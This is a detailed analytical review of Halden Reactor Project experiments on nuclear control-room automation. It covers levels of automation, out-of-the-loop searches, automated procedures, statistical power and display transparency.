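| Scenario | Automatic activities | Minutes of automatic activity | Manual replacements | Minutes of manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 35 | 2 | 30 |

Subtracting manual from automatic counts gives 20 for A, 8 for B and 18 for C, so A is the most automated scenario and B the least. Subtracting the times instead gives 10, 50 and 5, which puts B first and C last. If the index uses only the minutes of automatic activity, B is still first but A is last. All three indices sound reasonable, but a different scenario comes last on each.

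Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty with the real data. None of their calculations matched the experts' classification, and they could produce almost any classification by changing the index. They offered the pessimistic interpretation that the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in real plant work.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning call it "a speculative endeavour" to assign real combinations of controllers, protections and programs to ranked levels. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that had given their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines abandoned the hierarchy because pilots can select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, so the combinations do not form a single scale.

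The 1998 reanalysis supports a narrower conclusion than the pessimistic one. The indexes measured how active the devices were, not how much authority they had. A controller that makes small adjustments for an hour produces a lot of activity, while a protection system that shuts down the reactor acts only once but with far greater consequences. A different kind of measure might have matched the experts' judgments. The unstable rankings are also unsurprising, given only six scenarios and many possible indexes.

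The ranking problem is less serious when researchers automate more and more steps of one procedure, as Halden did in its next experiments on the degree of automation, because each version does everything the previous one does and more. But a designer of an adaptive system cannot assume that all configurations fit on a single scale from less to more automation, because one with more active controllers may still leave the operators with more decisions.

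### The 2009 search for operators who had lost track

By 2009, Halden had automation that could run most of a plant start-up. In an experiment with the HAMBO simulator, it carried out the process control tasks that took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent reactor power. It also did basic monitoring for deviations while systems were in their normal states. The operators supervised it and helped when systems failed. None of them were used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

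The experiment varied the displays, the complexity of the scenarios, and the staffing arrangements, including crews with more than one reactor unit. The search for out-of-the-loop events was an additional, exploratory study of the same sessions. The researchers predicted that such a high level of automation would produce these events.

The researchers collected five kinds of evidence: loss of situation awareness, poor task performance, video and simulator logs, interviews after the scenarios, and the live judgment of a process expert. The expert pressed one on-screen button when the crew seemed to go out of the loop and another when it returned.

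The researchers then filtered the data in stages. They first identified possible events by looking for outliers, such as unusually poor performance. Experts reviewed these and kept the ones that probably showed a crew out of the loop. A final expert analysis was meant to separate the true events from the rest. The filtering was necessary because a low score has many possible causes. For example, an operator may miss an alarm while talking to a colleague, or understand the situation but choose the wrong remedy.

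Jamieson and Skraaning's chart of the expert review shows 127 cases in which crews were in the loop and 17 in which they were probably out of it. The order of the presentation suggests that these 144 cases were the possible events from the search for outliers. If so, the 17 cases are 12 per cent of the possible events, and the proportion of all crew activity spent out of the loop would be much smaller.

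Experts then analysed the 17 probable events, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected degradation in performance was absent. This implies that the final analysis gave little support to the out-of-the-loop explanation. It is unclear how many of the 17 the experts confirmed as true events, or what they thought had happened in the others, so the conclusion is less informative than a report of zero confirmed events would be.

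Even confirmed events would not have shown that automation caused them, because crews also lose track of plants they run largely by hand. To attribute the events to automation, researchers would have to apply the same search to similar sessions with less automation and find fewer events.

### Evidence of poorer detection

An earlier account of what appears to be the same automation reports more mixed results. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), the report of a Norwegian human factors meeting, includes a presentation by Jamieson on a Halden "plant automation" agent that also worked toward 50 per cent reactor power. Overall task performance did not differ with and without the agent, but detection performance was worse with it.

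Poorer detection is one of the first effects to expect when operators stop watching closely, but a total score can hide it. Suppose a scenario has 10 points, 3 for noticing problems and 7 for dealing with them. Without the agent, a crew gets 2.5 for noticing and 5 for dealing with them, and with the agent it gets 1.5 and 6. Both totals are 7.5, although the crew noticed much less with the agent. These invented figures show how both of Jamieson's findings could be true.

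The agent's design may have protected the crews from worse consequences. When the agent encountered a problem, it paused and kept the plant in its current state until an operator pressed "Continue". In one example from the presentation, it stopped because of a problem with the steam that seals the turbine shaft and waited for the operator to solve it. The crew thus learned that something was wrong and had time to investigate.

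Taking over when automation pauses safely is much easier than taking over from a controller that masks a fault until it can no longer compensate. It is also easier than taking over when automation stops and the plant keeps changing. The 2009 experiment may show that crews can cope with highly automated plants that pause safely, but not that they can cope with sudden or hidden failures. Operators still found the agent's strategy unclear while it was paused, and they wanted more control over it.

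### How much an unsuccessful search can show

The Halden search had several strengths. The participants were professionals, the simulated plant behaved realistically, and the researchers combined several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one questionnaire. They also expected to find out-of-the-loop events, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the outcome. If high automation quickly and regularly left professional crews unable to manage a plant, the researchers should have found clear cases.

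Rarer or less dramatic effects would be much easier to miss. Suppose this kind of automation would put one crew in five out of the loop at some point during a study. The chance that none of *n* crews would be affected is then 0.8ⁿ. A study with eight crews, like the Halden experiment on crew awareness, would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding no events, even if the researchers recognised every one that occurred.

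More generally, if a search finds no events in *n* independent crews, the highest event rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit) is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 31 per cent for eight crews and 14 per cent for twenty. It would be only 2 per cent for 144 independent cases, but cases from a simulator study are not independent, because the same people, with the same training and habits, produce many of them. Adding scenarios shows more about how those crews behave but little about how other crews would.

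Having few crews also makes it difficult to compare average scores. Wickens and colleagues raised this objection to a different Halden experiment with eight crews, and argued that researchers who claim no effect must show that they could have detected one. An experiment in which eight crews each work in two conditions will reliably detect a difference only if it is larger than the typical variation in that difference from crew to crew. It could therefore miss a smaller loss that might still matter for safety.

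The staged filtering removes false alarms, but each stage can also discard real events, which later stages cannot recover. If each of three stages kept 80 per cent of the real events, only 51 per cent would remain. A search for outliers can also miss problems that affect all crews, since a crew stands out only if it does worse than the others. If the automation made every crew slightly slower to notice problems, no crew would look unusual.

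An expert in the gallery can see what operators do and hear what they say, but has to infer what they understand. While nothing is going wrong, a crew that has lost track of the process may behave exactly like one that is following it. The students in Manzey's experiment who checked every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis might have seemed in the loop to an observer in a gallery.

The novelty of the automation could have raised or lowered the number of out-of-the-loop events. Operators who had never seen a computer start up a whole plant may have misunderstood the automation, which would have led to more events than experienced users would have had. But they also had good reason to watch it closely, which would have led to fewer. Over-trust usually develops after automation has worked well for a long time, and a few simulator sessions cannot reproduce that.

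The operators also knew they were at Halden to be tested, with people watching and microphones and cameras running. They could expect something to go wrong in almost every scenario. An operator on an ordinary night shift may go months without a serious fault, and has much less reason to wonder whether the automation is masking a problem.

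## Halden's experiments with automated procedures and the dispute over them

Halden's researchers compared levels of automation in two experiments on following written procedures, several years before the 2009 search for out-of-the-loop events, which made no such comparison. People handled similar events while a computer carried out different amounts of the procedure. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed both experiments and found little sign of the routine-failure trade-off in either. Other researchers disputed their conclusion, and most of the argument concerns a single experiment with eight crews.

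### What a computer can do with a procedure

*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes three types of computerised procedure system, taken from an industry standard. A type 1 system displays the procedure text and may help operators keep their place. A type 2 system also reads plant data and checks whether each step's conditions are met, but it cannot operate equipment. A type 3 system can also send commands to the plant. Halden had studied such systems since 1985, and *Computerized operating procedures* describes the second version of its own system, COPMA.

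Following a procedure takes judgement even when every step is written down. Fernandes and colleagues cite a Halden study by Massaiu and Holmgren (2017) in which crews in complex emergencies sometimes made decisions or took actions that the current step did not call for. Sixty-seven per cent of these departures had positive consequences. A computer that executes the steps saves time, but the crew still has to understand the plant well enough to know when the steps do not fit the situation.

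### The FITNESS experiment

The first experiment used FITNESS, a full-scope simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF. Jamieson and Skraaning date it to 2001 in one part of their presentation and 2002 in another. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no significant effect on situation awareness, on workload, or on performance when something failed.

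The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the remaining variation. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the size of the experiment. If *n* people each work in all *k* conditions, the degrees of freedom are *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*n* − 1). F(2,10) therefore implies three conditions and only six people, assuming everyone worked in all three.

The participants' background matters because the dispute is about trained operators. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest, as a possible reason for the results, that the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators. A later table describes them as licensed, in exactly the same words it uses for the participants in the other experiment. The first description is probably correct, since it is specific and the suggested explanation depends on it. The wording in the table looks like a copying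 error.

The participants also worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Anyone who ignored the procedures would have made the conditions more alike, hiding both the benefits and the harms of the system. The original report concluded that "more sensitive and valid measures" were needed. The FITNESS result is therefore good evidence that automated procedures can speed up routine work, but weak evidence that they do no harm when something fails.

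### The HAMBO experiment

The second experiment took place in HAMMLAB in 2002, using the HAMBO simulator and COPMA. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked under four degrees of automation, one manual and three with increasing support. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used the results to test the routine-failure trade-off, although the original researchers had not designed the experiment for that purpose.

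Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which lasted about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, the small valves that operate the main relief valves, and checked that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. This meant the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automation could not continue. The right response was to close a separate block valve.

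A disturbance followed, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, and the relief system operated again. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, coolant would escape through the stuck valve and the temperature would fall too fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. The researchers wrote four variants with different valves and disturbances and assigned them at random to the four degrees of automation.

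| Measure | With more automation | F(3,63) | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference | | |
| Task performance (OPAS) | No significant difference | | |
| Workload | No significant difference | | |
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulties | More difficulty | 5.12 | 0.20 |

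Partial η² is the share of the variation that the conditions account for, once the stable differences between participants are removed. It follows from the F value and its degrees of freedom:

partial η² = (df₁ × F) / (df₁ × F + df₂)

For awareness, this is 8.04/71.04, or 0.11. Jamieson and Skraaning instead report 0.30, which comes from a test for a straight-line trend across the four degrees of automation. The test is reasonable because the trade-off predicts a steady fall in awareness, and it gave a clearer result (p = 0.01) than the overall comparison (p = 0.05). But the 0.30 applies only to the straight-line part of the variation, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.41 and 0.20 for the operators' ratings.

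The degrees of freedom correspond to 22 participants, close to the 24 people in eight crews of three. The researchers probably treated each person's questionnaire as a separate data point and lacked usable answers from two people. If so, the F values somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because three operators who have just worked through the same scenario and talked about it do not give independent answers. Solving the problem together, for example, may raise all three members' scores.

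### The claim about trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the experiment added to the evidence against applying the trade-off to complex work. Awareness had risen with automation instead of falling, and the expected drops in workload and performance had not appeared. They advised practitioners to be cautious about extending predictions from simple tasks to complex ones.

Jamieson and Skraaning had also picked out the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Only one, on aircraft icing, showed better routine performance with more automation. One with military personnel showed worse routine performance, and the other two showed no significant difference. None of those that measured awareness or performance after a failure found a significant loss.

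The HAMBO experiment is also on this list, with a τ of 0 for workload and +1, the highest possible score, for awareness. The +1 is hard to justify because the meta-analysis treats non-significant differences as ties, so it would require every degree of automation to differ significantly from every other. That would normally take an F value several times larger than 2.68. Awareness scores trended upward, but the data don't show a clear ranking of all four conditions.

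### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment had not properly tested the trade-off because the failure was in a valve, not in COPMA, the procedure system. A proper test would have required COPMA to stop working, recommend a wrong step, or fail to report a critical state. They thought it plausible that a working aid would help crews deal with a plant fault, and that crews would then perform better with more automation.

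The two researchers answered that automation depends on the equipment around it. Operators have to deal with the loss of an automatic function whether a software fault or a stuck valve caused it. A critic who rejected most of their other arguments agreed that the failure was representative of many that occur in practice.

The valve fault was more than an ordinary plant fault because it stopped the automation and left the crew to solve the problem. But the automation stopped in a way that helped the crew, who could see that something was wrong when COPMA reached a step it could not complete. The students in Manzey's experiment had no such cue when their aid gave a wrong diagnosis that looked like its correct ones. The HAMBO experiment tested how crews recover when automation visibly stops, but did not test whether they notice when it is wrong.

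In 2018, Taylor and colleagues studied failures of the procedure system designed for a newer reactor, the AP1000. According to Fernandes and colleagues, operators checked the steps themselves whatever the system indicated, but sometimes missed its wrong indications. These could be especially hard to detect when they matched what the operators expected. When the system lost track of their place or failed completely, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached. Wickens and colleagues wanted to see these kinds of failure tested. To test the trade-off, researchers would also have to examine whether these failures do more harm as the degree of automation rises.

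These experiments also provide little evidence about how much automation helps while it works. The HAMBO experiment did not measure routine performance, as Wickens and colleagues pointed out, so it cannot show whether crews gained anything in exchange for a later loss. The FITNESS experiment did show a routine gain, but with about six people, most of whom were not operators.

### What the awareness score measured

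After each scenario, operators completed the IPAQ questionnaire, rating the importance of eight plant parameters from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers scored each answer only as agreeing or disagreeing with that of process experts, because they had found that subtracting one rating from the other gave operationally misleading results.

The questionnaire grew out of an attempt to measure awareness without interrupting the crew. Halden's researchers first tracked how much operators looked at the parts of the displays that experts considered important in each scenario. In two studies, this eye-movement measure correlated with SACRI, the laboratory's freeze-and-question method, with a magnitude of about 0.5. But analysing the eye-movement recordings by hand took too much work, so the researchers replaced them with questions about importance. The correlations lend some support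 to the eye-movement measure, but they do not show that the questionnaire measures the same thing.

Critics objected that the questionnaire came too late. An operator who took ten minutes to understand the stuck valve could give the same answers as one who understood it immediately, and the delay is what matters in an emergency. The two researchers replied that the valve problem recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were using this knowledge instead of recalling an isolated event. The recurrence makes forgetting less of a concern, but it makes the timing problem worse, because the crew had met the same fault three times by the end and even operators who were out of the loop at first had several chances to catch up.

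Jamieson and Skraaning also defended the questionnaire by arguing that its scores responded to differences between scenarios and that it had worked well in another HAMMLAB experiment, on teamwork. This shows that the scores are not random, but not that they reflect knowledge of current plant values, which an operator needs to take over.

One critic doubted the awareness result because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped a good deal. This criticism was mistaken, because overlap means little when the same people work in every condition. For example, if three operators score 40, 60 and 80 with low automation and 50, 70 and 90 with high automation, all three improve by 10 points, but the intervals around the two averages overlap almost completely because the operators differ so much from one another. The two researchers explained in their answer that the analysis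 used for the HAMBO data removes these stable differences between people.

### The operators' own ratings

In their ratings, the operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more difficulty carrying out the procedure as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues thought the paper gave these ratings too little weight, because the questions were directly about being out of the loop and the answers followed the predicted trend. They also asked why researchers would collect such ratings without intending to use them.

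The two researchers replied that the trade-off does not predict how operators perceive their cooperation with automation. The ratings might reflect unfamiliar equipment, a dislike of automation, or a wish to give the experimenters the answers they seemed to expect. These explanations are possible, but the awareness score also comes from a questionnaire that operators filled in after the event, and the paper relied far more heavily on that score than on the ratings.

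The ratings and the performance scores may both be accurate. Crews can compensate for awkward automation by checking and talking more, and so close the valve just as quickly. Another commentator thought the operators' complaints might be an early sign that they were nearing the limit of what they could manage. If so, a harder scenario might have produced a difference in performance as well.

### How large a loss eight crews could reveal

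Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It depends on the number of participants and on how large the effect is compared with the variation between participants.

Suppose high automation makes crews take 20 seconds longer on average to close the block valve. The standard deviation of the change is 40 seconds, because some crews slow down much more than others and a few get faster. The effect is then 20/40, or 0.5 standard deviations. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting effects of different sizes when each participant works in two conditions and the significance level is the usual 5 per cent.

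| Average change, in standard deviations | 6 people | 8 crews | 22 independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 23% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 49% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 65% | 83% | Over 99% |

An experiment with eight crews would therefore fail to detect the 20-second delay about three times in four. It would need about 34 crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The HAMBO experiment compared four conditions, so the exact figures differ, but its small number of crews limits it in much the same way.

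If the researchers analysed the questionnaires by person, the experiment had more power for the questionnaires than for response time and task performance. This may partly explain why all the significant results came from questionnaires. Workload is an exception if the operators rated that too.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the objection about the small number of crews. They rightly objected to calculating power from the observed effect. A non-significant result always gives low power when calculated this way, so the figure adds no information to the p-value. It would be more useful to calculate how likely the experiment was to detect the smallest delay that matters for safety.

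They also admitted that power might have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, so they reanalysed those measures with data from two more scenarios in the same series, which they said raised the power to 0.94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is their best answer to the objection, and it makes a large, consistent loss unlikely in scenarios of this kind. A small loss remains possible, because the power of 0.94 is for an effect of some assumed size. The extra scenarios also made the measurements of each crew more precise but did not add any crews.

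The other experiments with non-student participants have the same weakness. One military study had six participants and the other had three per condition. Critics noted that both showed trends toward worse performance with more automation (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07). In the third experiment, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14). A τ of 0 can therefore mean either that there was no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it, so four such results are not much stronger evidence than one.

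### Bayesian evidence for no effect

An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but cannot support it. One of the commentators in 2024 therefore recommended Bayesian analysis, both for new experiments and for the existing ones with professionals. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

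On the scale the commentator used, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate and above 10 strong. A factor near 1 means that the data hardly favour either hypothesis. The scale would therefore distinguish an experiment that found evidence of no effect from one that was too small to detect an effect.

The two researchers called the approach a compelling alternative, but worried that its answer depends on what the analyst expects beforehand. For example, suppose an experiment finds a difference in response time with a standard error of 10 seconds and a p-value of 0.70. The analyst has to specify how large the difference would probably be if automation had an effect, in this case with a bell curve centred on zero.

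| Standard deviation of the expected effect | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.4 |
| 30 seconds | 3.0 |
| 100 seconds | 9.3 |

The same data provide fairly good evidence against large effects but almost none against small ones. This is a reason to report the factor for several expected effect sizes rather than avoid calculating it. Reporting it this way would inform the dispute, since the two researchers suspected that any trade-off outside the laboratory was trivially small, while their opponents warned of losses that could be catastrophic.

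### Practice, surprise and competing work

Each crew met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios. Critics argued that the crews would no longer be surprised by it after the first scenario, and that the paper reported no test for order effects. The two researchers replied that they had randomised the order, as their experimental design requires. They also said that the crews had not simply learned the solution, since some never found it, others found it late, and response times varied considerably.

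These answers deal with only part of the problem. Random order prevents deliberate bias, but with eight crews, one degree of automation could still have come late more often than another by chance. A balanced plan would have put each degree in each position exactly twice. The two researchers agreed that such a plan would have been good practice, though it has drawbacks. The variation between crews shows that the fault remained difficult, but not that it remained unexpected, which matters because over-trust does the most harm when nobody expects a failure.

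Critics also suggested that operators are less likely to be out of the loop when they work through a checklist with no competing tasks. But the scenarios did have competing tasks, since crews had to monitor the plant and deal with several developing problems at once. Another suggestion was that COPMA's displays kept the operators well informed. The experiment varied the degree of automation but not the displays, so it could not test this explanation.

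These points stem from a disagreement about what the trade-off predicts. The two researchers treated it as a universal claim, so it should appear in any realistic experiment large enough to detect it. Their critics said that automation only makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, depending on the task, the display, training and other demands. The critics' weaker claim is more plausible, but a designer can use it only if researchers specify which conditions make the problems likely. Otherwise, its defenders can explain away any experiment that finds no effect.

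The critics also pointed to accidents. Gawron compiled a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in 2019, and one critic classified 58 per cent of them as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that professionals can lose track of automated systems in real work, but not that more automation makes this more frequent, because the list leaves out accidents with less automation and flights on which automation prevented an accident.

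Wickens and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex work, and this fits the evidence better than denying outright that it does. The HAMBO experiment gives designers reason to doubt that more automation of a procedure always leads to a large loss when the procedure cannot continue. It provides much weaker evidence about small losses, or about automation that fails without any sign.

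### Whether levels of automation help designers

Jamieson and Skraaning had already raised a broader objection in an exchange with David Kaber, an engineer who had led several experiments on levels of automation. By their account, Kaber acknowledged that experiments had produced inconsistent results and that predictions based on levels were imprecise. He still wanted to keep the levels because they were "handy" and the best that researchers could offer designers. He proposed more detailed models and more data to improve the predictions.

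Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone would ever collect enough data. They quoted Harold Price, who helped develop the NRC's allocation method. Price warned in 1985 that such methods need large amounts of human performance data, matched to the conditions of each new design, and that these data "probably never will" exist. More detailed levels would make the shortage worse, since each added distinction creates more combinations to test. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept itself was at fault, and preferred to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and draw design principles from the results.

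Both sides cited engineers' experience. Kaber pointed to the car industry's standard, which sorts driving automation into six levels. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the standard leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving. They also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger, whose group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings, asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. This anecdote comes from a single workshop, but it matches the experience of the airlines that abandoned a fixed hierarchy of levels.

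Levels of automation also leave out questions that came up when Jamieson and Skraaning helped to design concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest. Another was whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should be able to hear and take part. Two designs could have the same level of automation and differ on both points.

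Wickens (2017) defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns about using the trade-off model in design by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others. Levels may be worth keeping as a way to describe designs even if they predict performance poorly. The HAMBO experiment itself depended on ranking four versions of a procedure system from less to more automated.

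A designer can use levels of automation to describe how an adaptive system will change configuration when a crew is busy, but choosing the configuration requires predicting that the change will reduce workload without an unacceptable loss of awareness. The HAMBO crews, however, reported no significant change in workload across four degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also warned that if the right level depends on the circumstances and the operator's state, researchers may describe one situation after another instead of finding general rules. A designer would then have to test each configuration, and each change between them, with crews on the plant's own simulator.

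## Halden's experiments on showing operators what the automation is doing

The 2002 HAMBO experiment varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out but kept the displays the same. Halden's human-centred automation programme had already tried the reverse, varying how much of the automation's activity operators could see. Its hypothesis was that operators fall behind because that activity is hidden. If so, a better display could help them without changing how work is divided between them and the computer.

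### What an ordinary display leaves out

Suppose an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens. The pump may have failed, the command may not have reached it, or an interlock may be blocking the start because a valve is closed. An ordinary display may show a stopped pump in all three cases. The operator has to work out the cause from other readings, and may send a colleague into the plant to inspect a pump that isn't faulty.

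Other automatic devices can be just as hard to follow:

| Device | What the operator sees | What the display may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A steady water level | The feed valve is almost fully open |
| Limitation | Power rising more slowly than ordered | A temperature near its limit is the reason |
| Protection | A turbine that has shut down | Which measurement triggered the shutdown |
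| Sequence program | A start-up that has stopped partway | Which condition the program needs before it can go on |

Automation transparency is the principle that operators should be able to see directly what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, say the display should show the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. Designers expect operators to understand transparent automation better, be more satisfied with it, and trust and rely on it more appropriately.

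### The experiments of 2000 and 2001

The programme ran two closely related experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes the two interfaces. One gave explicit information about the automatic system's activity through graphics and speech, while the other gave only implicit information, so operators had to infer what the automation was doing.

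Spoken feedback reaches operators who are looking at something else, and everyone in the room can hear it. It also competes with the crew's conversation, which matters when a supervisor is reading out procedure steps. The explicit interface combined speech with graphics, so comparing it with the implicit one cannot separate the effect of the speech from that of the graphics.

Operators faced two types of automation malfunction with these interfaces. Using two types guards against judging a display by the one fault it suits, but averaging the results can be misleading. Suppose explicit feedback raises the score by 10 points when a device stops working and lowers it by 6 points when a device acts at the wrong time. The average gain of 2 points would probably look like no effect, although a designer would want to know about both results.

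The researchers assessed the performance of the "joint system", meaning the operators and the automation together. This measure makes sense for malfunctions, because a crew that quickly takes over from a failed controller can keep the plant steady. But a strong crew may also compensate for a poor display, which would hide the difference between the interfaces.

The first experiment found no clear effect of the interface on joint performance, but it showed specific changes the design needed. The second found a clear effect, and Britt and colleagues used the results to recommend how designers should provide explicit feedback.

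If the researchers made those changes before the second experiment, as seems likely, that experiment tested an improved display and did not simply repeat the first. The difference in results would then suggest that how a display presents the automation's activity matters as much as whether it does. Running two tests also raises the probability of at least one false positive, from the usual 5 per cent to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.95²) if the tests are independent. This weakens the evidence only modestly, but the second result would be more convincing if another group had repeated it with the same display.

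### Measuring cooperation

Halden's researchers also studied how well operators and automation worked together, and Skjerve and Skraaning published a journal article on the quality of this cooperation in 2004. In the 2002 HAMBO experiment, ratings of human-automation cooperation fell with more automation, although task performance did not change significantly.

Such a rating can reveal extra effort that does not appear in the plant data but leaves a crew with less spare capacity if something else goes wrong.

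Transparency is harder to judge from ratings. Operators can tell which interface gives them more information, and they may rate cooperation higher simply because they notice the added information. A higher rating is therefore good evidence that operators experience the automation differently, but weak evidence that they will handle a malfunction better.

### Which experiments are the same

Skraaning and Jamieson's 2019 paper covers three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic programs, which work on individual parts of the plant. Both appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. The benefits did not reappear in the third, where the automation took control of plant operations by carrying out procedures and dedicated displays represented it as an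 agent.

These are almost certainly three older experiments. Skraaning describes a later period when researchers statistically reanalysed the HAMMLAB experiments of 1997 to 2010, with transparency as one of the two main subjects. Jamieson and Skraaning list the human-centred automation experiments of 2000 and 2001, and report that the 2009 start-up experiment also varied transparency.

| Experiment in the 2019 paper | Probable original | Automation on display | Result in the 2019 paper |
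|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-Centred Automation, 2000 | Individual devices | Apparent benefit |
| 2 | Human-Centred Automation, 2001 | Individual devices | Apparent benefit |
| 3 | Coping with Automation, 2009 | An agent carrying out procedures | Benefit not replicated |

The third match is the best supported, because *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2019 paper for the results of a 2009 HAMMLAB experiment. The first two matches are based on the subject, the laboratory and the five types of device, which are the same as those in the NORS simulator.

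If the match is right, Halden has three transparency experiments, and the 2002 and 2019 papers describe the same two. In the 2002 paper, the first experiment showed no clear effect on joint performance, but in the 2019 reanalysis it appeared to support transparency. The reanalysis may have used different measures or a more sensitive statistical method. Either way, a benefit found in only one of two analyses is less secure than the clear effect in the second experiment, so the case for showing component-level automation depends mainly on the 2001 data.

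### The agent displays of 2009

The automation in the third experiment ran most of a plant start-up. Jamieson's 2011 presentation, in the meeting report edited by Johnsen, shows two displays that the Halden team designed for what appears to be the same automation.

The first display was an automation overview. Circles showed the automation's status and its planned activities for reaching its operational goal. Another area showed details of the current action, including the status of its steps and any alarms. Operators used this display for most of their communication with the automation. The second display showed the plant's progress from cold start-up to full power. It was divided into sectors, each representing part of the start-up procedure, and had a control for switching the agent between "Hand", in which it was inactive, and "Auto".

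Operators liked the design. They found that it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and the displays increased their trust in the automation. However, they detected problems less well with the agent than without it. That comparison does not show whether the displays caused the difference.

A separate comparison tested the effect of showing operators more, and Halden's researchers have described its result in two ways. According to the 2019 paper, the third experiment failed to replicate the earlier benefits, which is compatible with the display making no difference. The 2020 report goes further, citing the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can do harm by overloading operators and distracting them from their core tasks.

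### Why showing more may not help with an agent

One possible explanation is that an agent produces a lot of information that operators don't need. Suppose a display reports 60 automatic actions an hour and an operator takes 4 seconds to read each report, or 4 minutes in total. If one action in ten affects what the operator should do, and knowing about each of these saves 90 seconds of searching, the display saves 9 minutes. If the agent is carrying out a routine procedure and only one action in 60 matters, the display still takes 4 minutes to read but saves only 90 seconds.

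With these invented figures, the display saves time only if more than about 4.4 per cent (4/90) of the actions matter. Operators don't read every message, so the actual reading time would be lower, but they might skip a message that matters. The calculation also gives every minute equal weight, although time spent reading matters far more during a disturbance than on a quiet shift.

The location of the information could also matter. A marker beside a pump to show that an interlock is blocking it appears where the operator is already looking. An agent works across the whole plant, so its plans do not belong beside any single component, and the 2009 design put them on separate displays. While operators watch those displays, they are not watching the plant. Jamieson's presentation lists whether to integrate or separate the automation and process displays among the team's design decisions.

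An agent's intentions are also harder to show than a device's state. A valve is open or closed, and an interlock has a short list of conditions. To understand why an agent has paused, operators may need to know which goal it was pursuing, what it expected to happen, and what it will do when they tell it to continue. Operators in the 2009 evaluation found the paused agent's strategy unclear, despite the displays designed to explain it.

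Even a perfect display would not let operators influence what the agent does, and seeing a mistake coming helps them little if they cannot intervene. In the 2011 presentation, Jamieson contrasted two ways of thinking about design. One treats automation as a machine whose main fault is that people cannot see into it, so the remedy is to make it visible. The other treats it as a member of a team whose main fault is isolation, so people need to be able to direct it. In *New Concepts for Human Interaction with Process Automation*, Jamieson (2014) draws on earlier research to argue that cooperative automation has to be both observable and directable.

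This fits the 2009 operators' request for more control. Jamieson suggested that they might adjust the agent's autonomy, its speed, and how it handles errors. Slowing the agent down before a delicate step, for example, would give operators time to check each action. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has established it by comparing an observable agent with one that operators can also direct.

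Jamieson also proposed a butler as a model for automation in the 2014 presentation. A butler has considerable authority within a restricted area, speaks briefly and predictably, and directs the other staff so that the employer does not have to. Automation built this way would coordinate the plant's automatic devices and give operators only as much detail as the situation required. It would show operators much less than a fully transparent agent would, so it is a poor choice if they are expected to catch its mistakes.

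These explanations assume that transparency works differently for agents, but the experiments give this only limited support. The two effects may not differ, even though one experiment found a significant benefit and the other did not. Suppose transparency raises the score by 10 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, with a standard error of 4 points in each. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, which could easily be chance.

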